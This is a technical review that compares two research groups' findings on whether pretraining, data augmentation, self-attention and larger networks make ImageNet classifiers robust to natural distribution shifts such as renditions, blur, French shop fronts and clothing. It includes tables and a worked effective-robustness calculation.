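Pretraining produced by far the largest improvement on ImageNet-R, but the main comparison omits it. In their supplement, Basart and colleagues tested Facebook's Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101, which Orhan had earlier tested on ImageNet-C. Its error on renditions was 24.2%, 33.3 points lower than the 57.5% for the same design trained only on ImageNet (the supplement gives the drop as 37.5%). Error on ordinary photographs fell only from 6.2% to 4.1%.

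*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) describes how this network learned from about a billion images, without anyone labelling them by hand, by predicting the hashtags that users had attached. If an image had several hashtags, each counted as an equal share of the right answer. The procedure didn't separate photographs from art, so a drawing tagged with an animal's name could serve as a training example for that animal.

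Basart and colleagues set the result aside because they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network. They had not seen the training images, and since renditions are common on Instagram, they had no reason to think that the training set left them out. They relied instead on ImageNet-21K, whose collectors had tried to exclude renditions, and concluded that pretraining hardly helps.

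Excluding the Instagram result is a reasonable way to study generalisation to unfamiliar pictures, but it changes the claim being tested. The original claim was that pretraining on larger and more diverse data improves robustness, and adding drawings is one way to make a dataset more diverse. Without the Instagram result, the study tests only whether more photographs help a network recognise renditions, and the evidence is one ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as much data. That supports a conclusion about ImageNet-21K but is too narrow to show that pretraining in general fails on renditions. For someone who needs a classifier that works on drawings, the Instagram network was by far the best choice in the study.

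The two results do not prove that renditions explain the difference. The Instagram dataset is about 70 times the size of ImageNet-21K, its labels are hashtags, and the network pretrained on it was larger, any of which could have contributed. Other researchers later tested the explanation directly by removing renditions from the training data.

The paper's abstract also says that the new augmentation method outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. This is true on ImageNet-C, where the ResNeXt-101 scored 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix and 51.7 with Instagram pretraining (lower is better). But on ImageNet-R, the augmented network's error rate was about twice that of the pretrained one (47.9% against 24.2%).

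### Two methods tested on ImageNet-Sketch

Smaller experiments on ImageNet-Sketch followed the same design with methods aimed at local detail. The first method was patch-wise adversarial regularization, for which Wang and colleagues had built the dataset. The early layers of a convolutional network compute a list of numbers for each position in an image, describing the small patch around it. Wang and colleagues added a side classifier that is trained to predict the class of the whole image from one patch's numbers at a time. If it succeeds, that patch alone contains enough information to identify the class.

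Training then pushes in opposite directions. The side classifier adjusts its weights to minimise L_patch, its average loss over all positions. The main network adjusts its own to minimise

L_main − λ·L_patch,

where L_main is the usual classification loss. The main network therefore does best when it classifies the whole image correctly but its early layers reveal as little as possible about the class in any single patch.

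Wang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training images) with this penalty. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. The network correctly classified 1,617 drawings it had previously got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 it had previously got right. It now recognised an Afghan hound it had mistaken for a mop, for example, but it also labelled three keyboards as crossword puzzles. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an AlexNet trained for five more epochs without the penalty, so some of the gain could come from the additional training.

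Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, changed the training images instead. Their program left about half of the images unfiltered. For each of the others, it picked a filter size of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, filled the filters with random numbers and used the filtered picture for training. A 1-pixel filter changes only the colours, while larger ones also scramble details smaller than the filter. Larger shapes survive because similar patches produce similar outputs. A grey sky might turn orange, but all of it does, and its border with a roof stays in place. As in AugMix, training penalised differences between the network's predictions for different versions of an image.

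Random convolutions raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.3% to 18.1%. They raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 20.2% to 28.8%, and a variant that blends each filtered picture with the original raised it to 30.7%.

The results on ImageNet-R were weaker. The ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 37.4% on ImageNet-R but fell from 88.2% to 83.7% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Xu and colleagues point out that the gap between the two shrank, but about half of that reduction came from the lower accuracy on photographs. The blended variant's accuracy was 35.8% on renditions and only 72.7% on photographs, so its gap shrank mostly because accuracy on photographs fell. This is surprising, since blending was meant to protect accuracy on images like those in the training set.

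Some of the benefit of random convolutions on sketches may come from changing colours rather than scrambling texture. On the sketches in PACS, random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 55.3% to 62.4%. Random convolutions raised it to 68.5%, so the colour changes alone achieved about half of that gain.

The two AlexNet results on ImageNet-Sketch are hard to compare directly because their baselines differ by 1.8 points, more than the gain from Wang and colleagues' penalty. That gain may also depend on the set-up. When Xu and colleagues added the penalty to their own PACS baseline, average accuracy over five runs went from 66.6% to 66.7%, but when they ran Wang and colleagues' version, they got a gain of about 1 point.

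### Single runs and unmatched training

Basart and colleagues report one result per network, with no repeated training runs. Training involves random choices, so networks trained with identical settings differ slightly in accuracy, and they differ more on unfamiliar images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this with 1,000 ResNet-18s trained identically on ImageNet. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, so two identical runs could differ by 0.7 points on sketches.

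If ImageNet-R is similar, the gains of 5 points or more are far too large to be luck. CBAM's 0.7-point improvement and the 0.2-point widening of its gap could both be luck. The 1.1-point gain from ImageNet-21K pretraining is probably real but small. In their summary table, though, Basart and colleagues reduce each claim to a plus or minus for each test set, and pretraining and self-attention both get a minus on ImageNet-R. A minus means either evidence against a method or a lack of evidence, so readers cannot tell a harmful method from one with a small or uncertain benefit.

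Differences in training are a bigger worry for the large gains. The AugMix ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues released had trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual 90, and its scores match those of the AugMix network in Basart and colleagues' ImageNet-C results. DeepAugment adds two distorted copies of every training image, tripling the images in each epoch. The comparison does not include a ResNet-50 trained equally long on unaltered photographs, so it cannot show how much of either gain came from longer training.

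Networks with the same error on ordinary images can score differently under distribution shift. The baseline ResNet-50 in the AugMix paper and the one in Basart and colleagues' comparison both have 23.9% error on ImageNet, but their mean corruption errors are 80.6 and 76.7. Basart and colleagues also got 80.6 when they trained a ResNet-50 with different code. Details of training or scoring can apparently change a result by about 4 points without affecting accuracy on ordinary images.

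A method's side effects can vary too. DeepAugment slightly improved ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy in Basart and colleagues' experiments. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), it reduced ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points, from 69.5% to 65.1%, while AugMix reduced it by less than 0.2 points. The lower starting accuracy suggests a smaller network, which may have had more trouble learning from heavily distorted images. Basart and colleagues tested DeepAugment on renditions using only ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, neither of which is that small.

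## The same methods tested on blur, shop fronts and clothing

Renditions differ from photographs mainly in texture and style. Basart and colleagues tested whether methods that help with renditions also help with blurry photographs, with shop fronts from other years, cameras and countries, and with clothing photographed in other ways. The best methods for renditions also helped with blur. None of the augmentations they tried helped much with French shop fronts, and the gains on clothing were about what would be expected from better ordinary accuracy. They concluded that no method they tried consistently improves robustness.

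### Blurry photographs

The table compares each network's mean error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of artificial blur with its error on the photographs in Real Blurry Images.

| Network | Error on artificial blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) | Change, artificial (points) | Change, real (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 65 | 58.7 | – | – |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59 | 54.8 | −6 | −3.9 |
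| + CBAM self-attention | 62 | 56.5 | −3 | −2.2 |
| + adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | +9 | +12.9 |
| + speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | −3 | −1.8 |
| + style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | −4 | −2.0 |
| + AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | −11 | −4.3 |
| + DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | −10 | −4.5 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | −20 | −7.0 |
| ResNet-152 (larger model) | 58 | 54.3 | −7 | −4.4 |

Every method that reduced error on artificial blur also reduced it on real blur, and the networks rank in a similar order on both. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix did best. It makes slightly more mistakes than the baseline on ordinary ImageNet photographs (24.2% against 23.9%), so a general improvement in accuracy cannot explain the result. Basart and colleagues take the blur results as further evidence that synthetic interventions can help with natural shifts.

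However, the gain on real blur was only about a third of the gain on artificial blur (7.0 points against 20). Pretraining and the larger network kept about two thirds of their gains. As a result, AugMix beats ResNet-152 by 4 points on artificial blur but is level with it on real blur, so testing on artificial blur alone would overstate AugMix's advantage.

Augmentation may have an advantage on ImageNet-C because the test consists of digitally altered ImageNet photographs. AugMix and DeepAugment also train a network on such photographs, though they avoid the corruptions used in the test. Real blurry pictures may also have poor light or bad framing, which these methods might do little about.

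Small differences on Real Blurry Images mean little. Self-attention's gain of 2.2 points amounts to 22 photographs, and four of the networks are within 0.6 points of each other. Each error rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, but comparisons between networks are more precise because they all classified the same photographs. The precision of a comparison depends on how often the two networks disagree, which Basart and colleagues do not report.

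They also published an error rate for each kind of blur, but the figures for ResNet-152 are wrong. They are 67, 81, 66 and 74, compared with 61, 73, 61 and 64 for ResNet-50, which would make the larger network worse on every kind. The same four numbers appear in the supplement's ImageNet-C results, where they are normalised scores, which Hendrycks and Dietterich defined as a network's error divided by AlexNet's. The figures for the other networks are plain error rates, so ResNet-152's can't be compared with them.

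The mean of 58% for ResNet-152 seems right. ResNet-50 has both error rates and normalised scores, and comparing them implies that AlexNet's error was between 78% and 82% on each kind of blur. Multiplying ResNet-152's normalised scores by AlexNet's errors gives error rates of about 54%, 66%, 52% and 59%, which average 58%.

From these results, Basart and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". That goes further than their evidence, because blur accounts for only four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and they did not collect photographs of objects in real fog or snow, or photographs with real camera noise. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi, 2023) later ran a broader test of 100 ImageNet models on 8,900 photographs taken by blind people, and found that the models performed poorly on low-quality images.

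### Shop fronts

For StreetView StoreFronts, Basart and colleagues trained each network on North American shop fronts from 2019. The table shows the error rates, with the gap between French and ordinary shop fronts in the last column.

| Network | Ordinary test set (%) | Old camera (%) | 2017 (%) | 2018 (%) | France (%) | Gap for France (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 29.5 |
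| + speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 57.4 | 28.9 |
| + style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 59.3 | 29.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 59.1 | 28.6 |
| + AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 28.8 |

Error roughly doubles on French shop fronts whichever augmentation is used, and the size of the increase barely changes. Changing the camera or the year adds at most 1.4 points to the error. Every network did slightly better on pictures from 2017 than on those from 2018, even though 2017 is further from the training year. These small effects are unsurprising, since Basart and colleagues had found no consistent visual difference between years or cameras.

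Three of the four augmentations made the network worse, even on ordinary shop fronts. DeepAugment raised error on them by 3.3 points, although it had slightly reduced error on ImageNet. This may be because signs often identify the business, and a distortion that leaves a dog recognisable can make lettering unreadable, but nobody tested this explanation. AugMix reduced error in France by 1.3 points, but it also reduced error on ordinary shop fronts by 0.6 points. With about 10,000 images per test set, each error rate has a margin of about 1 point, so this is weak evidence that AugMix helps.

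Basart and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failure in France. Augmentation may mainly correct a reliance on texture, which isn't the problem here, or existing augmentations may not be varied enough to imitate differences in architecture. If the second explanation is right, a better augmentation method could still help. But some differences, such as the word "boulangerie" on a bakery's sign, are probably beyond any method that only distorts the American training images.

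The French test set may also contain more of the business types that are hard to recognise in any country, which would raise the error rate even if each type looked the same in both places. Basart and colleagues do not report error rates by business type, so readers cannot check this.

The shop-front tests tried each augmentation on its own. They didn't include pretraining, which might have helped if the larger dataset included shops from more countries, or the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which did best on renditions and blur. Results on other kinds of images are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a satellite-image benchmark in which specialised pretraining gave no advantage in new places, while Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, improved results for the regions where models did worst by building location into the model.

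### Clothing

An image in DeepFashion Remixed can show several garments, so Basart and colleagues evaluate networks by mean average precision instead of top-1 error. The network gives each image a score for each of the 13 types of clothing. To calculate average precision for skirts, for example, researchers sort the images by their skirt scores, highest first. At each image that really shows a skirt, they calculate the share of images so far that show one, then average these shares. If only two images show skirts and they come first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. If all the skirts come first, it is 100%.

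Mean average precision combines the results for the 13 types of clothing. According to Basart, common types count for more. Higher scores are better, unlike with the error rates above.

| Network | Ordinary test set | Mean of eight shifted sets | Gap (points) | Clothes not being worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (baseline) | 77.6 | 55.1 | 22.5 | 50.5 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 80.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 63.0 |
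| + Squeeze-and-Excitation self-attention | 77.4 | 55.3 | 22.1 | 52.9 |
| + random erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| + speckle noise | 78.9 | 55.8 | 23.1 | 55.7 |
| + style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 58.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 23.4 | 54.6 |
| + AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 23.1 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152 (larger model) | 80.0 | 57.1 | 22.9 | 57.7 |

The shifted scores differ by only 3.2 points between the worst network and the best, and they mostly follow the ordinary scores. Pretraining shows this most clearly, since it raised both scores by 3.2 points and left the gap at 22.5. The pretrained network is still the better choice for labeling clothes. But Basart and colleagues write that nothing substantially improved the shifted scores beyond what ordinary performance explains, and they see no clear evidence in the result for any of the four claims.

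Random erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images, was included because it imitates a partly hidden garment. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer raised it more, to 43.2, and also brought a larger gain on ordinary images.

About half of pretraining's total gain across the eight sets came from clothes that nobody is wearing, where the score rose from 50.5 to 63.0. Scores on small garments, large garments and large zoom rose by only 0.6 points each. ImageNet-21K has far more classes than ImageNet, so it may include more pictures of clothes on hangers or laid flat, but nobody has tested this.

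That gain did not recur in a second experiment, in which Basart divided the clothing data differently and used a ResNet-101 as the baseline. Pretraining now lowered the score on unworn clothes from 60.7 to 59.2 and the mean over the eight shifted sets from 57.5 to 57.3, although it raised the ordinary score from 78.7 to 80.7. Its shifted score was the best of any method in the first experiment but next to last in the second.

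Self-attention, by contrast, made almost no difference in the first experiment, which used Squeeze-and-Excitation, but had the highest mean (59.1) in the second, which used CBAM. The network and the data also changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change altered the ranking. But differences of 2 or 3 points between methods on this test are not stable.

The test sets themselves also raise questions. Garments that are only slightly hidden should be easier to recognise than the moderately hidden ones in the ordinary test set, yet the baseline scores 51.5 on them, 26 points below its ordinary score. Medium zoom (48.7) is much harder than large zoom (73.3), even though large zoom is further from the training images. (The results also list "side/back" as a shifted viewpoint, but that is the training viewpoint, so it presumably means front views.)

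Some of the gap between ordinary and shifted scores could come from a different mix of clothing, not just the change in zoom or visibility. Average precision depends on how common a garment is, because sorting the images at random gives a score roughly equal to the share that show it. If a smaller share of the test images show each garment, scores fall even if the garments are no harder to recognise. This matters less for comparisons between methods, since all are tested on the same images.

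### How the claims were scored

Basart and colleagues call their summary grid of pluses and minuses "highly simplified". A minus, again, can mean harm or just a lack of evidence. The main paper leaves out ImageNet-A, but the supplement includes it:

| Claim | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
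| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

Every row has at least one minus, which is the basis for finding that no method consistently helped. For three of the four claims, though, that finding depends on how the clothing results are scored, or on the clothing and rendition results together, because those methods were never tested on shop fronts.

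Basart and colleagues do not say how large a gain must be to earn a plus, and they judge the datasets differently. Pretraining gets a plus for reducing error on blurry photographs by 3.9 points, but a minus for raising the clothing score by 3.2 points, because its ordinary clothing score rose just as much. They did not make this comparison for the blurry photographs, which would require each network's error on sharp photographs of the same 100 classes, and they do not report those errors. Pretraining also reduced error on ordinary ImageNet by 1.5 points, so some of its gain on blur probably comes from better general accuracy.

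The finding looks much weaker if any improvement on the shifted images counts as help. ResNet-152 and ImageNet-21K pretraining both beat the baseline on all five datasets where Basart and colleagues tested them, and AugMix beat it on all six where it was tested. AugMix reduced mean corruption error by 11.4, and top-1 error by 4.3 points on blurry photographs, 5.0 on renditions and 1.3 on French shop fronts. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.6 points and the mean clothing score by 2.2. The gain on French shop fronts could partly be chance, and longer training may have contributed to the ImageNet results.

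The finding is better supported if only gains beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts are counted. No method clearly changed the clothing gap, and no augmentation clearly changed the gap for France. But some of the pluses also become doubtful, especially on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, for networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet goes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152 gained 3.9 points on ImageNet-A and CBAM gained 4.7. The trend would predict gains of that size from an improvement of little more than half a point in ordinary accuracy, and both networks had improved by more than that.

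Both standards are reasonable. Someone choosing a classifier for blurry photographs wants the fewest mistakes, whatever the reason for the improvement. But a robustness researcher wants to know whether a method makes a network less sensitive to the change itself, and a gain that is just as large on ordinary images doesn't show that. The grid mixes the two standards, so its pluses cannot simply be added up.

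The minuses cover different results. On shop fronts, augmentation gets a minus because AugMix improved accuracy only slightly, while DeepAugment and style transfer clearly reduced it. On clothing, the same methods get a minus even though they all raised the score. On ImageNet-A, AugMix raised accuracy from 2.2% to 3.8%, and DeepAugment raised it to 3.5%. These gains are small, but with 7,500 photographs they are unlikely to be due to chance in which photographs were chosen.

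The rows also combine methods that behave differently. "Self-attention" means CBAM on blurry photographs but Squeeze-and-Excitation on clothing, so the plus and the minus are for different modules. The minus for "Pretraining" on ImageNet-R is based on ImageNet-21K and leaves out the large gain from Instagram pretraining. On ImageNet-A, Instagram pretraining raised a ResNeXt-101's accuracy from 10.2% to 45.4%, by far the best result in the comparison.

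The grid led Basart and colleagues to a broader hypothesis that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model determines how well it handles every natural shift. DeepAugment is perhaps the best example. It reduced error by 6.1 points on renditions and 4.5 on blurry photographs but raised it by 2.4 points on French shop fronts. However, it raised error even more on ordinary shop fronts, so DeepAugment may suit this task badly rather than make networks more sensitive to a change of country.

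The evidence better supports a narrower claim in the paper's abstract, that some methods consistently help when textures and fine detail change but not with other shifts such as a change of country. Augmentation improved results on artificial corruptions, real blur and renditions by more than ordinary accuracy can explain, but it barely changed the gap for France. The evidence on geography is thin because it comes from one country and four augmentations, each tested alone.

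Basart and colleagues recommend evaluating ImageNet models on many kinds of shift, and at least on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Augmentation does well on both, so a researcher who used only these two would miss the kind of failure that appeared on French shop fronts.

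## Comparing hundreds of existing models at equal accuracy

Taori and colleagues quantify the stricter of the two standards in Basart and colleagues' grid, which counts only gains beyond what better ordinary accuracy would explain. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, most of them already trained and released by other groups, under 213 conditions.

This is an observational design. Unlike Basart and colleagues' modified ResNet-50s, these networks differ in many ways at once, so comparing any two of them cannot show which difference mattered. But the collection is large enough to show reliably how accuracy under shift normally rises with ordinary accuracy.

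### The models and the tests

The models fall into three groups. Standard models, from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNets, trained only on ordinary ImageNet and without a robustness intervention. Another 86 models have an intervention, such as adversarial training, data augmentation or a modified architecture, and 30 used more training data. (The paper gives 78 standard models, which would make 194 in all, but its published list contains 88.)

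The make-up of these groups affects the results. The list of 86 intervention models includes 27 that use the same modification, a filter that makes a network less sensitive to small movements of the image, and another 14 that are ResNet-50s trained on particular corruptions. Any correlation across the group therefore gives extra weight to methods that exist in many versions. The standard group includes networks with Squeeze-and-Excitation and EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, so the baseline already contains some of the self-attention and augmentation that Basart and colleagues count as interventions.

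Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic, mainly 38 corruptions at five levels of severity. Seven are natural: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each collection has one test that uses single frames and another that counts an answer as correct only if the network also gets up to 20 similar neighbouring frames right. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch appear in an appendix that replies to Basart and colleagues.

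### Effective and relative robustness

Suppose one network classifies 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted images correctly, while another classifies 90% and 76% correctly. The second network is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues use this example to argue that accuracy on ordinary images is a confounder. It affects accuracy under shift and differs between the networks, so comparing only the shifted scores does not separate sensitivity to the shift from general accuracy.

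Their solution is to ask how well a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would do on the shifted images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure each standard model's accuracy on the ordinary test set (acc₁) and on the shifted one (acc₂), using the same classes for both.
2. Transform both accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.
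3. Fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies, with slope a and intercept b.
4. Convert the line back to ordinary percentages. For a model with ordinary accuracy x, the predicted accuracy under shift is β(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(a·logit(x) + b)).

The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy on the shifted images:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. A positive value alone does not make an intervention useful, because the intervention could have lowered both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. If f′ is the model f with an intervention added, then

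τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

They count an intervention as useful only if both numbers are positive.

### A worked example with ImageNet-R

The error rates that Basart and colleagues report for two standard networks illustrate the calculation, although a proper fit uses many more networks. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs and 36.1% of renditions, and ResNet-152 correctly classifies 93.2% and 41.3%. The logit transform turns these accuracies into the points (2.456, −0.571) and (2.618, −0.352). The line through them has a slope of 1.356 and an intercept of −3.90.

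The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an ordinary accuracy of 92.0%, or 2.442 after the transform. The line gives 1.356 × 2.442 − 3.90 = −0.59, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 35.7% on renditions. The network's actual accuracy there is 46.8%, so its effective robustness is about 11 points. The table shows the same calculation for other versions of ResNet-50. These are illustrative figures from the two-point line, not published results.

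| Intervention | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) | Predicted accuracy (%) | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 35.7 | +11.1 | +10.7 |
| Style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 | 32.1 | +9.4 | +5.4 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 37.9 | +4.3 | +6.1 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 39.8 | +1.3 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 93.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 | −3.1 | +1.1 |
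| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 8.2 | +23.2 | −4.7 |

The result for DeepAugment with AugMix is close to the 10.2 points that Taori and colleagues calculated from their full set of standard models. ImageNet-21K pretraining slightly improved accuracy on renditions, but by less than the line predicts, so its effective robustness is negative.

AugMix and style transfer raised accuracy on renditions by similar amounts, but their effective robustness differs by 8 points. AugMix raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.8 points, while style transfer lowered it by 1.0. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs raises the predicted accuracy on renditions by almost 5 points, so this small difference has a large effect on effective robustness.

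The figure of +23 for adversarial training is unreliable because that network's ordinary accuracy is 17 points below ResNet-50's, while the two networks that define the line are only 1.1 points apart. Predictions outside this range can be far off. The ResNet-18 that Xu and colleagues tested classified 88.2% of photographs correctly, and for that accuracy the line predicts 23.6% on renditions, but the network scored 33.1%. If the line is drawn through ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 instead, the score for adversarial training drops from +23 to about +9, and the score for DeepAugment with AugMix drops from +11 to about +8.

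Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a network can rise above even a well-fitted line by replacing some of its answers with random guesses. If ResNet-50 guessed at random on about 19% of images, its accuracy would fall to 74.9% on photographs, the same as the adversarially trained network's, and to 29.4% on renditions. The adversarially trained network gets 31.4% on renditions, so its effective robustness is only 2 points higher than the guessing ResNet-50's, whichever line is used. Relative robustness is negative for both, because each is less accurate on renditions than the ordinary ResNet-50.

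### Results on photographs and video

On ImageNetV2, the standard models lie almost exactly on a line (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit is nearly as good on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust (both 0.95), and looser on YTBB-Robust (0.83). Most interventions leave a model close to the line. On ImageNetV2, for example, effective robustness is −0.5 points for a ResNet-50 with AugMix, +0.7 with DeepAugment and −0.1 with both. Differences of this size mean little, because an ordinary ResNet-50 scores −0.8 and GoogLeNet, another standard model, scores +1.0.

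Models trained on more data did best, but their gains were small and uneven. Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the highest score on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 points. The best of Facebook's Instagram-pretrained networks scored about 1.5. A very large EfficientNet that used JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, scored 1.1, while a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection scored −0.2.

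To test whether the number of images matters, Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and one thirty-second of ImageNet. They also cut the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Ordinary accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind therefore seem to raise ordinary accuracy without improving effective robustness. The models trained on extra data may have benefited from more varied images instead, although these results don't rule out a benefit from the number of images that appears only with datasets larger than ImageNet.

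ImageNetV2 may leave little room for improvement. Taori and colleagues assume that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap, because people do about equally well on the old and new images. But if Engstrom and colleagues are right that only 3.6 points of the drop are unexplained, a gain of 2 points is a large part of what any method could achieve.

The best-known number in the paper is the correlation between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is only 0.24 across the nonstandard models. This shows that a good score on corruptions is a poor guide to effective robustness on ImageNetV2. It is weaker evidence about natural shifts in general, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies, and small random differences can hide a relationship. The correlation is about zero for ObjectNet, but 0.61 for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust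 and 0.52 for single frames from YTBB-Robust.

A few augmentations did help on YTBB-Robust. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on single frames by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4. Video frames often contain compression artefacts, which could explain this result, but training on greyscale images also helped. Taori and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and they note that the gains did not appear consistently on other natural tests.

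On the tests that require correct answers across neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 for YTBB-Robust. This makes sense, since adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer when the pixels change slightly. But on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

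### Results on renditions and sketches

Effective robustness varies far more on ImageNet-R. The highest score, 29.1 points, belongs to a model trained on extra data. The large EfficientNet that used JFT-300M and the networks pretrained on Instagram images form the best group on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Again, extra data did not always help. Several ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on YFCC, a collection of 100 million Flickr images, scored near or below zero.

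Among models trained without extra data, the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R is 22.7 points, achieved by an adversarially trained network with denoising layers, which smooth the network's intermediate values. Its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7 points, unlike that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the worked example. Adversarial training can therefore improve accuracy on renditions in some designs, but this result does not separate its effect from that of the denoising layers.

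The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points with ResNet-50 and 11.2 with ResNeXt-101. The most accurate model trained only on ImageNet was an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples alongside ordinary images. It classified 57.8% of renditions correctly, compared with 52.1% for the augmented ResNeXt-101. Its effective robustness was lower, at 7.5 points, because its higher accuracy on ordinary images accounts for more of its success.

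Across all the models, robustness to corruptions is again only weakly correlated with robustness to renditions (0.35). But for interventions other than adversarial training, the correlation is 0.76. ImageNet-C scores are therefore a useful guide to robustness to renditions within this group, which includes most of the augmentation methods, though the results for speckle noise and style transfer showed that the guide is inexact.

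### Where the two groups disagree

The dispute arose partly because Basart and colleagues were answering the 2019 manuscript, which did not cover ImageNet-R. By the time of the 2020 paper, Taori and colleagues had tested the DeepAugment networks themselves and found "substantial effective robustness" on renditions. The two groups therefore agree that an augmentation method can help with at least one natural shift, but not with every shift. Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and Basart and colleagues found that no method they tested helps consistently.

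The two groups also agree more about ordinary accuracy than their wording suggests. Basart and colleagues concede that it strongly predicts accuracy under shift, but add, as a correction, that it is "not decisive". Effective robustness would be a pointless measure if ordinary accuracy decided everything, and Taori and colleagues list many exceptions. One is ImageNet-C, where the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 14.2 points of effective robustness, slightly more than the 13.3 points of a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test's own corruptions.

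Researchers still disagree about how far ImageNet-C can stand in for natural tests. Basart and colleagues call their results on renditions and blur a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Taori and colleagues conclude that an average over many corruptions does not predict natural robustness in general. The correlations support this more cautious view, since they range from about zero on ObjectNet to 0.76 for one group of methods on ImageNet-R. But they also show that "little to no transfer", the phrase in Taori and colleagues' abstract, poorly describes the results on renditions.

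A correlation also does not mean that training on a corruption will help. Scores on images with altered brightness correlate at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in one version of the test, but networks trained on such images do not have substantial effective robustness on the dataset shifts.

The two groups agree on the numbers for larger models but define robustness differently. Basart and colleagues treat ResNet-152's gain over ResNet-50 on renditions as evidence that larger models are more robust. Taori and colleagues include both networks among the standard models used to fit the line, so they treat the gain as the expected result of better ordinary accuracy. A larger standard model can score well on their measure only by doing better than other standard models with the same ordinary accuracy.

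Taori and colleagues and Basart and colleagues both found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave little or no benefit, while pretraining on Instagram images gave a very large one. They draw different conclusions because they disagree about whether the Instagram result should count. Taori and colleagues call more diverse data the main exception to the rule that robustness interventions fail, while Basart and colleagues say that pretraining hardly helps on ImageNet-R.

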